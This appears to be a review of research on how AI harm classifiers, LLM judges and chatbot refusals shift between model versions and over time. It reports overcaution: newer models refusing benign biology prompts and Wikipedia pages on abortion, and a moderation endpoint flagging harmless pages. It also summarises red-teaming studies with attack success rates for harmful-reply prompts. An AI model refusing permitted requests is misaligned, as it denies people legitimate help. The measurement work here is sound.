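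On sentences from four datasets, two of these 35 copies gave conflicting verdicts 8.3% of the time on average. At least one copy disagreed with the rest on 34.2% of sentences. That figure is higher because it grows with the number of copies, and the split was typically about five copies against thirty. For a second classifier, trained on different data, the two figures were 6.9% and 23.9%. A platform that replaced one copy with another would therefore change about 7% or 8% of its verdicts, even if it kept the same rules, data and design.

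These classifiers are small and old by current standards. The published version was right only 58% to 68% of the time on three of the four datasets, and better classifiers may disagree less. But on ToxiGen, theDataset its training data came from, it was right 83% of the time, and pairs of copies still disagreed on 6.8% of sentences.

The copies disagreed more on sentences that had divided human annotators. They also gave conflicting verdicts on some sentences where the annotators were unanimous. This suggests that not every disagreement between copies is a sign of a borderline case, but a few unanimous labels don't prove that a sentence is clear. If 80% of people would call a sentence toxic, three people picked at random would all agree about half the time.

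### Direct tests on moderation

Few published studies compare how successive versions of a model judge the same content. The closest is *SLM-Mod* (2024), which tested the May and August 2024 releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same comments from Reddit communities. The models judged whether each comment should be removed, which is close to judging whether it is harmful but also depends on each community's rules.

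The August release was only slightly less accurate than the May release (65.8% vs. 67.7%), but it caught only 44.7% of the comments that should have been removed, down from 55.7%. It missed 2,166 comments (10.7%) that the May release had correctly flagged. The May release would probably have judged some of these differently on a second run, but random variation would not lower the catch rate by 11 points across thousands of comments.

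The August release also wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments. The published averages imply that the share of comments flagged fell from roughly 38% to 29%, as if someone had raised the threshold. A community relying on the May release would have found its moderation more lenient three months later, with almost the same accuracy.

There is less evidence on guard models. Each of the four versions of Meta's Llama Guard has a different base model. This is a much bigger change than a new random seed, so we should expect more flips than Gomez and colleagues found.

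*Poly-Guard* (2025), a collection of safety tests based on written policies, scores all four versions on the same data. In one set of 16 categories, the average score was zero for the first version, 0.686 for the second, 0.453 for the larger model of the third and 0.467 for the fourth. The last two averages are almost equal, but between those versions the score fell from 0.333 to zero in one category and rose from 0.733 to 0.867 in another. Some verdicts in those categories must have changed, although scores alone can't show how many.

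*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that the newer model behind OpenAI's moderation endpoint generally resisted attempts to disguise hateful text better than the older one, but this result compares overall rates on deliberately altered text.

Developers also publish their own comparisons, but the rates are hard to interpret without looking at individual cases. For example, translations lowered GPT-5.5's score for avoiding hateful output even though they were permitted.

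### Refusals

Researchers have compared refusals more carefully than harm verdicts. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 141 biology prompts to three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, five times each. The majority response did not change on any prompt between versions 4.5 and 4.6. Of 703 matched pairs of individual replies, six (less than 1%) switched between answering and refusing, three in each direction.

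Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts (16%) that version 4.6 had answered, and answered none that version 4.6 had refused. Random variation would have produced changes in both directions. The researchers had classed 21 of the 23 prompts as benign and two as borderline, and they found that version 4.7 was no better at catching harmful requests. An update can therefore change how a model treats a whole subject and affect easy cases more than difficult ones. The researchers decided which prompts were borderline, though, and their choices may not match the prompts that people would disagree about.

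*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) concludes that refusal and compliance are more stable within model families than between them. On ToxiGen prompts, for example, the rate of unnecessary refusals rose only from 6.62% for Llama 2 7B to 8.61% for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper suggests that one version can reasonably represent a family's safety behaviour.

That may be true of a model family's general character, but with these refusal rates, the share of responses that changed could be anywhere from 2%, if the newer model refused everything the older one did, to about 15%, if the two models refused entirely different prompts. The refusal rate can also jump from one version to the next, as it did with Opus 4.7.

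### Harmful output

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, studied what models wrote, not what they labelled harmful. A team of 26 specialists wrote 726 prompts intended to provoke harmful replies, half text only and half text with an image. Ford and colleagues gave the prompts to four models and later to those models' successors. People rated each reply from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), producing 82,256 ratings.

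The paper reports an "attack success rate" for each model, but gives conflicting figures for GPT-4o. The main text puts the rate at 6.7% for prompts with images and 4.3% for text-only prompts, while the appendix gives 9% and 30%, or 19% overall. The appendix is more credible because its overall rate matches its tally of ratings, in which 19.2% of GPT-4o's ratings were above "not at all harmful". The eight-point rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in the paper's summary also fits only the appendix figures.

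The table uses the counts of ratings. A default refusal is a generic reply such as "I can't help with that".

| Old and new model | Rated at least mildly harmful | Rated at least moderately harmful | Default refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19.2%, 26.6% | 15.2%, 12.7% | 62.8%, 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 4.5 | 10.7%, 19.1% | 5.7%, 8.2% | 12.9%, 1.4% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62.4%, 54.9% | 53.4%, 43.4% | 2.1%, 0.8% |
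| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 38.6%, 33.9% | 30.9%, 26.9% | 31.1%, 40.0% |

Ford and colleagues count any rating above 1 as a success for the attacker, and by that standard GPT-5 was more harmful than GPT-4o. But the increase came entirely from "mildly harmful" ratings, which rose from 4.0% to 13.9%. If only moderate or worse harm counts, GPT-5 was slightly less harmful. Both measures rose for Claude.

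The change in raters is a bigger problem. Seventeen people rated the first generation and twelve rated the second. Apparently nobody rated both, since the statistical analysis of refusals includes 29 participants. If the second group was stricter, the newer models would seem more harmful even if they weren't. Stricter raters couldn't explain every change, since ratings of the Pixtral and Qwen models became less harsh. But raters disagreed most often about whether a reply was harmless or mildly harmful, and most of the increase in harm ratings for GPT and Claude was between those two levels.

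The fall in GPT's refusals may help explain this. A generic refusal is easy to rate, while a reply that discusses a dangerous topic without revealing much is harder. Raters gave the same rating 79% of the time for GPT-4o but only 62% of the time for GPT-5. The new model seems to have produced more borderline replies, though the change of panel could also explain some of the drop in agreement.

Ford and colleagues attribute Claude's low harm ratings to frequent refusals, but their counts don't support this. Only 12.9% of the ratings for Claude Sonnet 3.5 were default refusals, far fewer than for GPT-4o.

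### Three ways a judge can change

If a new version gives different verdicts, a developer needs to know whether adjusting the threshold would restore the old ones. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, address this with a simple model of how a judge scores an item *x*:

*s*(*x*) = *g*(*w* · *z*(*x*) + *b*)

They used the formula for research proposals, but it can also describe harm scores. *z*(*x*) would then be the judge's assessments of a post, such as how threatening it is and whether the author is only quoting a slur. The weights *w* determine how much each assessment counts, *b* sets the general strictness, and *g* converts the total into a score. A new version of the judge can differ in any of these four parts.

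A change in *b* moves the origin of the scale, so all items seem more harmful or all seem less harmful. A change in *w* can reorder the items. If *g* becomes too flat, the judge gives nearly every item the same score. The table shows invented harm scores for four posts, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Post | Old version | Origin moved | Order changed | Resolution lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to a named person | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
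| Reclaimed slur | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Insult without a slur | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Soup recipe | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

If the new version lowers every score by the same amount, the reclaimed slur changes from flagged to safe, but lowering the threshold to 0.4 restores all four verdicts. If the new version scores the insult above the slur, the two swap verdicts. Two of the four posts are still flagged, but no threshold can flag the slur without also flagging the insult. If the new version gives all four posts the same score, every threshold flags either all of them, including the recipe, or none.

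A change of order is the most troubling of these for borderline cases, because such cases often depend on how much weight each consideration gets. Some indirect evidence suggests that models weigh moral considerations differently. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave models a survey about values and found that they differed from one another and from a representative human sample, and that the differences grew with the models' capabilities. But Kirgis did not ask the models for harm verdicts, and compared models in general rather than each version with its successor.

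### Version changes in judges of research proposals

Zhang and Yang tested three version changes on proposals based on submissions to machine learning conferences. They kept the proposals, the instructions and each version's weights fixed. The table gives changes in strictness in standard deviations of the scores. The next column shows how many of the old version's top 30% of proposals dropped out under the new one, and the last column shows how much higher this was than when the same version scored the proposals twice.

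| Version change | Average change | Top 30% replaced | Excess over a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (possibly zero) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The new versions of Qwen and Gemma replaced almost the same share of the top proposals, but about 25% of Qwen's would have changed in a rerun anyway, compared with only about 4% of Gemma's. Nearly all of Gemma's turnover therefore came from the new version.

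Zhang and Yang classify Qwen's change as mainly a shift of the whole scale, with the new version more lenient towards weak, middling and strong proposals alike. Even so, a simple conversion from old scores to new ones explained less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores changed, so a developer could correct the average without restoring most of the individual scores.

Gemma's average hardly changed because large movements cancelled out. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. If a guard model changed similarly, its flag rate could stay steady while it became stricter on one kind of post and more lenient on another.

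The new version of Mistral scored proposals less finely than the old one, giving 93% of them the same score. Between versions, 59% of the top proposals changed, not far from the 70% expected from two random selections. The judge still wrote a different, specific explanation for each proposal, and its lists of defects still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones. Someone who checked a harm judge by reading its explanations could miss this kind of failure.

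The failure also depended on the task and the wording of the instructions. Rephrasing them restored some of the variation in scores. On code reviews, the same version change made the judge more lenient but no less able to tell good from bad. A harm judge that works well on hate speech after an update might therefore still fail on self-harm.

Greater knowledge in the new version could explain all these changes. Zhang and Yang tested this by giving both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap between versions by at most about 0.14 standard deviations, and irrelevant facts in the same format had a similar effect. The facts covered few of the flaws that expert reviewers had identified, so better evidence might narrow the gap further. Context could also matter more for posts than for proposals, because a missing fact, such as a friendship between two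 users, can decide the case.

They also compared dated versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.73 standard deviations, and 33% of the proposals ended up on the other side of a cut-off. Recalibrating the scores reduced this to 19%. This result is the closest to a flip rate at a moderation threshold, and it suggests that a new threshold would fix some flips but leave many.

Zhang and Yang tested the common assumption that newer judges are harsher. Qwen became more lenient, so the assumption doesn't hold as a general rule, but a handful of version changes is too few to show which direction is more common. They also found that switching to a different model family was at least as disruptive as changing versions.

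### Judges of essays and answers

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade student essays and planned the main analyses before collecting the data. The comparison of versions used 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam, which is marked out of 1,000. A negative change means the newer version gave lower marks.

| Version change | Change in average mark |
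|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would produce. For comparison, reducing the randomness of a single version's answers moved its average mark by no more than nine points. Claude Sonnet's marks first became more generous and then much harsher, so the direction of one update doesn't predict the direction of the next.

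Sunkavalli expected updates to change how strict the models were but leave their agreement with human marks about the same, within 0.02 on weighted kappa, which penalizes larger disagreements more. None of the five version changes met this standard. Agreement clearly changed in four, and the result for Llama was inconclusive.

Correlation with human marks would have shown little of this. All 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, even though their average marks differed by up to 219 points. Correlation measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together, so it stays the same if one judge takes 100 points off every essay. But that deduction can move essays below a threshold. Researchers who validate a harm judge by correlation alone could therefore overlook a change that flips many verdicts.

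A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its average mark drop by 133 points with no change in the essays. Recalibrating each version against 100 essays marked by people removed almost all of this drop, but disagreements about individual essays remained. Across the judges, correcting each judge's average reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160, which is still large. Researchers who track hateful posts over several years could use the same method to correct their totals, but a model change would still alter which posts are labelled hateful.

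The small change for Opus fits with *RefusalBench*, which found that the same update barely changed refusals. Some updates may be minor. But Sunkavalli ran all the judges through one cloud service, so some of the differences could come from how the service ran each model.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four successive releases of the MiniMax model, from M2 to M2.7, as judges. On three datasets in which the judges chose the better of two answers, accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of the nine comparisons was statistically significant.

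The comparison used McNemar's test, which doesn't detect changes from right to wrong when they are balanced by changes from wrong to right. The results therefore show that the releases were about equally accurate, not that they made the same choices. The judges could change their choices, as MiniMax M2.7 did in 14.7% of cases when the two answers appeared in the opposite order.

In the same study, moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up raised accuracy on a test of difficult comparisons from 46% to 62%, and raised it by less on ordinary comparisons. Further increases in size produced no reliable improvement. Using a larger judge from the same family therefore does not guarantee better verdicts, even where a correct answer exists.

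### Predicting which items will flip

A platform with millions of posts can't have people check every verdict after an update, so it would help to know in advance which verdicts are likely to go wrong. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs across six updates to small open models, using multiple-choice questions, maths and programming. No sign was best for every task and update.

Among multiple-choice questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model's low confidence was the best predictor of its errors. In the larger test, when a question the new model got wrong was paired with one it got right, it was less confident on the wrong one 82% to 85% of the time. For harder maths and programming, it was often more useful to compare how likely each version was to produce the same answer.

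Confidence was much less useful when Sheng and Lu included questions the old model had got wrong, which a platform can't filter out unless it knows the correct answers. The figure fell to between 59% and 63%, where 50% is chance. Low confidence also marks questions that both versions get wrong, so it no longer singles out those that only the new version gets wrong.

A platform that runs both versions on the same posts can see directly which harm labels flipped, so it doesn't need to predict flips from warning signs, many of which require running both versions anyway. It still can't tell which flips are mistakes, and borderline cases may have no agreed answer. Prediction is therefore most useful when running both versions on every post would cost too much. The new version's confidence could then help the platform choose which posts to send to the old version as well.

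Sheng and Lu also tried using the old model's answer for the 10% of items that seemed most at risk. In one maths test, the new model's confidence identified 40% of the answers the update had broken. But using the old model's answers also brings back some of its mistakes, and only one of the three version changes they highlight clearly improved accuracy overall, by 1.8 percentage points. A platform that values consistency might still keep the old version for borderline posts, but only while the provider still offers it.

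## Live services tracked over months

A developer can run two versions of a model side by side, but users of a live service often can't, because they have only a name and the provider decides which model it refers to. Researchers check for changes by sending the service the same set of texts at intervals and comparing its verdicts. They call a change in these verdicts over time "drift."

### Perspective API, from launch to closure

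Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API in 2017. The free service scored comments from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Labelling a comment toxic is close to judging it harmful, although a rude comment may harm nobody. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the New York Times used it on readers' comments. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 61 used it to grade the output of language models, 50 to measure online discussions and 29 to filter training data.

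Jigsaw retrained the model without offering pinned versions or a changelog, and it warned that the online group where it announced updates would not cover all of them. Someone with two scores from different months therefore couldn't tell whether the same model had produced them.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its creators had split each sentence into an opening, which researchers use to prompt a language model, and a continuation. Perspective had scored the openings before September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues scored them again in February 2023. At a threshold of 0.5, the number of toxic openings fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way,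 a flip rate of roughly 10%. (Both papers put the fall at 49%, but these counts give 46%.)

No new threshold could have restored all the old labels, because the 232 openings now score higher than the 10,000 that used to score above them.

The choice of sentences probably exaggerates the fall. The dataset has equal numbers from four bands of Perspective's original scores, so it contains many sentences with unusually high scores, which tend to move back towards the middle when rescored. But scores also fell for text not selected this way. For UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, the average score of the most toxic of 25 continuations dropped from 0.332 to 0.236 within a few months of publication.

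Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the output of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that was about six months old and kept the scores each model received when it joined. The share of output rated toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank, so at least 11 changed rank only because other models' scores changed. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, where first is least toxic, even though its text was the same.

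Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026. After that, nobody will be able to check a published score or score new text for comparison with an old study. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers with older scores for the same texts can use this archive to measure drift, but they can't use it to find out how earlier versions would have scored a text. Jigsaw would have to release the old models for that, and Hartmann and colleagues have asked it to.

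### ChatGPT in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer. People labelled the replies. The study therefore measured refusals, not harm verdicts. GPT-4 answered 21% of the questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. Between 16 and 26 of GPT-4's responses must therefore have switched between answering and refusing, and between 6 and 10 of GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5's net change of six questions could be partly chance.

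The models Chen and colleagues tested are long out of date, but their comparison with repeat runs is still useful. On a survey of opinions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June versions. When Chen and colleagues ran the same version twice, 2.8% of answers differed for March and 7.0% for June. The version change therefore altered roughly four to ten times as many answers as a rerun did. They report no rerun comparison for the sensitive questions.

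A change in output format can look like a loss of ability. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% after the June version started putting quotation marks around its code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of that version's programs worked. Similarly, a researcher who searches a judge's replies for an exact word such as "harmful" could mistake a change of format for a change of verdict.

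### OpenAI's moderation endpoint on Wikipedia pages

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a system that tests live services on 3,121 Wikipedia pages about social issues, using the same revision of each page every time. Every week it submits the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which returns harm verdicts. Every two weeks it asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page and records whether they refuse.

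The table shows how many pages received inconsistent results and how the rate of flags or refusals changed between the first and last complete runs.

| Service | Inconsistent pages | Share of pages | Flagged or refused, first and last complete run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 173 | 5.55% | 4.85%, 5.14% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 92 | 2.95% | 0.32%, 2.38% |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 1.99% | 0.77%, 1.17% |
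| DeepSeek, English | 7 | 0.22% | 2.60%, 2.54% |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 3 | 0.10% | 2.76%, 2.73% |

Nearly all of the endpoint's 2.95% seems to come from one announced change of model rather than from drift. The first run, dated July 2024, used OpenAI's older text-only model, and the later runs used its replacement. The older model flagged 12 of 3,774 entries (a page counts more than once if it belongs to several topics). The newer one flagged 90 in June 2025, and 89 or 90 in every complete run until September. Flips in opposite directions are unlikely to have cancelled out week after week. Dai and colleagues also describe the endpoint as constant between public updates.

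The figure is therefore a rare direct comparison of how two versions labeled the same text for harm. The totals imply that between 78 and 102 entries (2.1% to 2.7%) changed label, with at least 78 going from safe to harmful and at most 12 from harmful to safe. Raw agreement was at least 97% because most encyclopedia pages are easy to label. Agreement on the "harmful" label was at most 24%, and only if the new model flagged everything the old one had.

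Violence accounted for 81.5% of the newer model's flags. The text flagged for violence included a passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter, and descriptions of police dramas. These flags fit OpenAI's broad definition of violence, but many people would not call the pages harmful. A platform that blocked whatever the endpoint flagged would have started blocking such pages when it moved to the newer model.

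### GPT-4.1, Israel and abortion

GPT-4.1 had the most inconsistent pages, but most of its refusals may have little to do with harm. It cited the length of the text in 69.8% of them, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. Length may not be the real reason, because GPT-4.1 called a page on the persecution of Uyghurs too long to repeat but repeated longer articles more than 380 times.

One of the most striking changes was in GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic "Israel Global Image", which rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September 2025. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been responding to pressure over the war in Gaza. But each topic has only about ten pages, so the rise amounts to about four more refused pages. If ten pages each had a steady 40% chance of refusal, one run would give two refusals or fewer and the next would give six or more about 3% of the time. Chance is therefore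 unlikely to produce such a jump in any one topic. It is more likely to produce one somewhere among the 421 topics that AI Watchman follows, although most of them have refusal rates too low for a jump that large.

The starting point is also doubtful, because the run of 18 August covered only 2,650 of the 3,774 entries, and incomplete runs can be badly misleading. DeepSeek's refusal rate in English appeared to jump from 2.54% to 4.66% in late August, when a run stopped after 1,480 entries, even though only seven pages ever changed. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no rise on Israel.

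The evidence on abortion is stronger because Dai and colleagues repeated the test. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two of the pages on abortion. In one case the stated reason was "detailed medical instructions or dosages", which presents the refusal as a judgement about harm. About a week later, GPT-4.1 was refusing three. Dai and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 four pages 100 times each.

| Page | Earlier result | Explicit refusals in 100 runs |
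|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Never refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (unrelated) | Never refused | 0 |

The third page would have counted as stable in the regular runs, even though GPT-4.1 now refused it three times out of four. If the chance of refusal had always been 75%, the model would have answered in two earlier runs only about 6% of the time. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably increased, but they can't say by how much because they hadn't repeated any page 100 times before the change.

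Counting refusals also misses changes in how often a model substitutes different text for what was requested. In April 2025, Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, and it instead produced a passage calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". They do not count such substitutions as refusals.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed (*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, 2026). They tested how the model behaved, not what it labelled harmful. They also used a model name that OpenAI can redirect, so the second test may simply have run on a newer model.

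*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a sudden change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a dated version of GPT-4o that should have stayed fixed. The researchers used it to judge AI agents that adapt to the judge's preferences. In May 2026, all eight runs showed a clear effect of the judge, averaging 1.176 on the paper's scale. In June, the effect was exactly zero in all eight runs. The paper describes a silent update as the only plausible explanation.

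The researchers confirmed that they had used the same procedure and model name, and chance can't explain the difference. But a weaker effect would normally vary a little from run to run. A result of exactly zero in every run could also mean that the software reading the judge's replies had stopped recognising them, as happened with GPT-4's code in 2023.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reported a smaller change in how Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered questions about moral dilemmas. Over seven weeks, the measured effect of option order on its answers shifted by 0.091 under the same model name. The least stable part of the system was how much reasoning the model did when it could choose the amount. If Anthropic kept its promise not to change the weights behind a model ID, the shift came from the surrounding software or from chance.

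Huang also repeated thousands of identical questions to three other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two weeks. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer 85.6% of the time after intervals of between three days and two weeks.

Luna's result is more likely to be random variation than rapid drift. Its answers matched 82.5% of the time after about three days and 85.7% after about two weeks, so agreement did not decline with time. Its average position on the dilemmas also barely changed. Huang ran all the models at temperature 1, which allows plenty of random variation.

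### Chatbots tested every day for a month

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) reports the most frequent tracking. Twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, five chatbot configurations rated 40 actions by US presidents and 15 possible reforms through the web pages that ordinary users see. The configurations were Mistral's chatbot, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of effort. The chatbots were judging policy rather than harm, but these questions, like borderline cases of harm, have no agreed right answer.

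The chatbots scored each presidential action from −5 to +5. Two runs of the same configuration on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Runs 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points for every configuration except Mistral's. Chatbots from different companies, and the two Claude models, differed from each other by 0.67 to 0.88 points on the same day. Scores therefore differed less between runs a month apart than between models.

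Part of the difference between days came from the test itself. Vasilyev shuffled the list of items every day but used the same order for both runs that day. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day, and the new order is a more likely cause than one more day of news. Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points, again excluding Mistral.

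Gradual drift was therefore small, but Vasilyev also found three abrupt changes.

| Chatbot | When | What changed | What a user could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Five days between 15 and 21 September | Scores of zero rose from at most 2.5% to 8% at one effort level and 14% at the other | Nothing |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Six days between 18 and 24 September | Comments became 16% longer, and the model rated reforms as less effective and less disputed | When asked, it gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January |
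| Mistral | From 27 September | Confidence in its scores for actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and the scores became milder | A renamed option and, a day later, a missing one |

Only Mistral's change lasted until the end of the study. Opus went back to normal on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and Vasilyev doesn't know what caused the episode. Tests in August and October would have missed it. Testing one day every two weeks would have had about a one in three chance of hitting one of the five unusual days. If a platform's harm judge had an episode like this, the platform might treat posts differently for a week and find nothing wrong when it investigated later.

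### Web, programming and local access

The same model can give different results depending on how people access it. On ChatGPT's website, the moderation endpoint also checks the user's text and the model's reply, according to earlier research that Dai and colleagues rely on. Developers who call GPT-5 from a program can skip that check. Dai and colleagues imitate the website by counting an entry as blocked if GPT-5 refuses it or the endpoint flags it. In early September 2025, GPT-5 refused 44 entries and the endpoint flagged 90, so the endpoint would account for at least two-thirds of the blocked entries. If OpenAI updated only the endpoint, ChatGPT's users could therefore see a large change that developers using GPT-5 alone would not.

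Command-line tools, which let people use a model by typing into a terminal, add their own text to what the user types. Huang intercepted what three of them sent. Even at its most minimal setting, the Claude tool added about 500 characters of instructions and reminders to a 1,295-character question. OpenAI's Codex added about 1,070 tokens describing four software tools. For Sonnet 4.6, Huang estimated the command-line tool's effect on the order measure at 0.034, with an uncertainty range of −0.028 to 0.153. The tool may therefore have had no effect, or a larger one than the passage of seven weeks did.

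Researchers who run a downloaded model on their own computers decide when it changes, so its verdicts can't drift because of a provider's update. For new research on toxicity, Hartmann and colleagues recommend downloadable models with clear version numbers. Dai and colleagues tested a model whose weights DeepSeek publishes, but they used DeepSeek's own service, which often refused by returning the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of a reply. An error like this probably comes from a filter outside the model, in which case a downloaded copy would not produce it.

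### Tracing a change to its cause

Someone outside the company can show that a service now responds differently to the same text, that the difference is larger than the variation between reruns, and roughly when it began. The cause is much harder to establish, because new weights, a new filter, different hidden instructions or a different router could all produce the same change in verdicts. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeats a fairness test on a dated version of GPT-4.1, using exactly the same prompts both times, and cautiously treats any difference only as a change in what the model name returned. Of the four models in the first round, only this one was still available under the same name for the second.

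Comparing related services can narrow the possible causes of a change. Opus 5's two effort levels changed together, so Vasilyev concludes that the cause was something they shared. GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel rose while GPT-5's did not, which is evidence against a policy that OpenAI applied to all its models at once. A downloaded copy would be a useful control for DeepSeek. If the hosted service changed its response to a page and the copy did not, the cause would have to be an update to the service.

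A change in refusals that coincides with news is weaker evidence. Texas legislators passed a bill against mailing abortion pills on 3 September 2025, the same week that GPT-5 began refusing pages on abortion. Dai and colleagues mention the bill but say they can only speculate about a connection. With hundreds of topics under observation, refusals on some will happen to change in a week when those topics are in the news.

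Changes to the monitoring can also look like changes to the service. From mid-August 2025, when a model refused a page because of its length, AI Watchman shortened the page and resubmitted it, which would lower the refusal rate even if the model stayed the same. When GPT-5 arrived, Dai and colleagues had to write an almost entirely new list of phrases for recognising refusals. A model that starts refusing in words not on the list will seem to refuse less often.

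*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* criticizes earlier studies of drift, including Chen and colleagues', for not stating how small a change they could detect. With one response per page in each run, even large changes are easy to miss. If a page's chance of refusal rises from 60% to 90%, a run before the change and a run after it will still give the same result 58% of the time.

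One run of AI Watchman costs about $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5, so sending every page 100 times would cost thousands of dollars. Sending only 100 disputed pages 100 times each would cost about as much as three runs, or roughly $165 for GPT-4.1 and $450 to $630 for GPT-5.

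## Written rules that leave cases open

When a service changes its verdict on a case, the written rule may have allowed both verdicts. If a rule permits two readings, a new model version can switch from one to the other without making a mistake. A company might then need a clearer rule to prevent such changes, because a better model might not be enough.

### Requests that set two values against each other

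Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for gaps in the rules. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests in which serving one value meant sacrificing some of the other. One request asked for an exciting story about two 14-year-old shoplifters with no moral lesson. Another asked for a paragraph assuring a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud would halve its IT costs. Many of the requests have little to do with harm. Because all of them are meant to make values conflict, models will disagree about them far more often than about ordinary requests.

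Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 requests, and Claude Opus 4 scored how strongly each answer favored or opposed each value. At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 of the requests, and most of the models diverged widely on over 70,000. The scores were based on the models' answers and didn't measure which requests the models would label harmful.

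To test whether the rules caused the models' disagreement, Zhang and colleagues checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Three judges (Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole document and decided by majority whether each answer complied. Answers they found ambiguous counted as failures. All five models failed on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least.

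If a rule is clear, at least one of five widely differing answers should be acceptable. If all five fail, the rule may be impossible to satisfy. Under the Model Spec, for example, models should assume that users have good intentions but also avoid enabling harm. If a risky request could also serve legitimate research, answering it may enable harm, and refusing it may fail to assume good intentions.

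Most of the disagreement was of a different kind, though. The table gives the results for 1,000 requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly.

| Result for the five models | Share of requests | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All comply | 17.9% | The rules allow very different answers |
| Some comply and some fail | 77.0% | The rules favor some answers, and some models didn't give them |
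| All fail | 5.1% | The rules conflict, or every model made a mistake |

On this evidence, the models are at fault more often than the rules. But the judges were not very consistent. Over 5,000 answers, their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.42, and pairs of judges agreed between 68% and 77% of the time. Inconsistent judging could explain some of the mixed results in the middle row.

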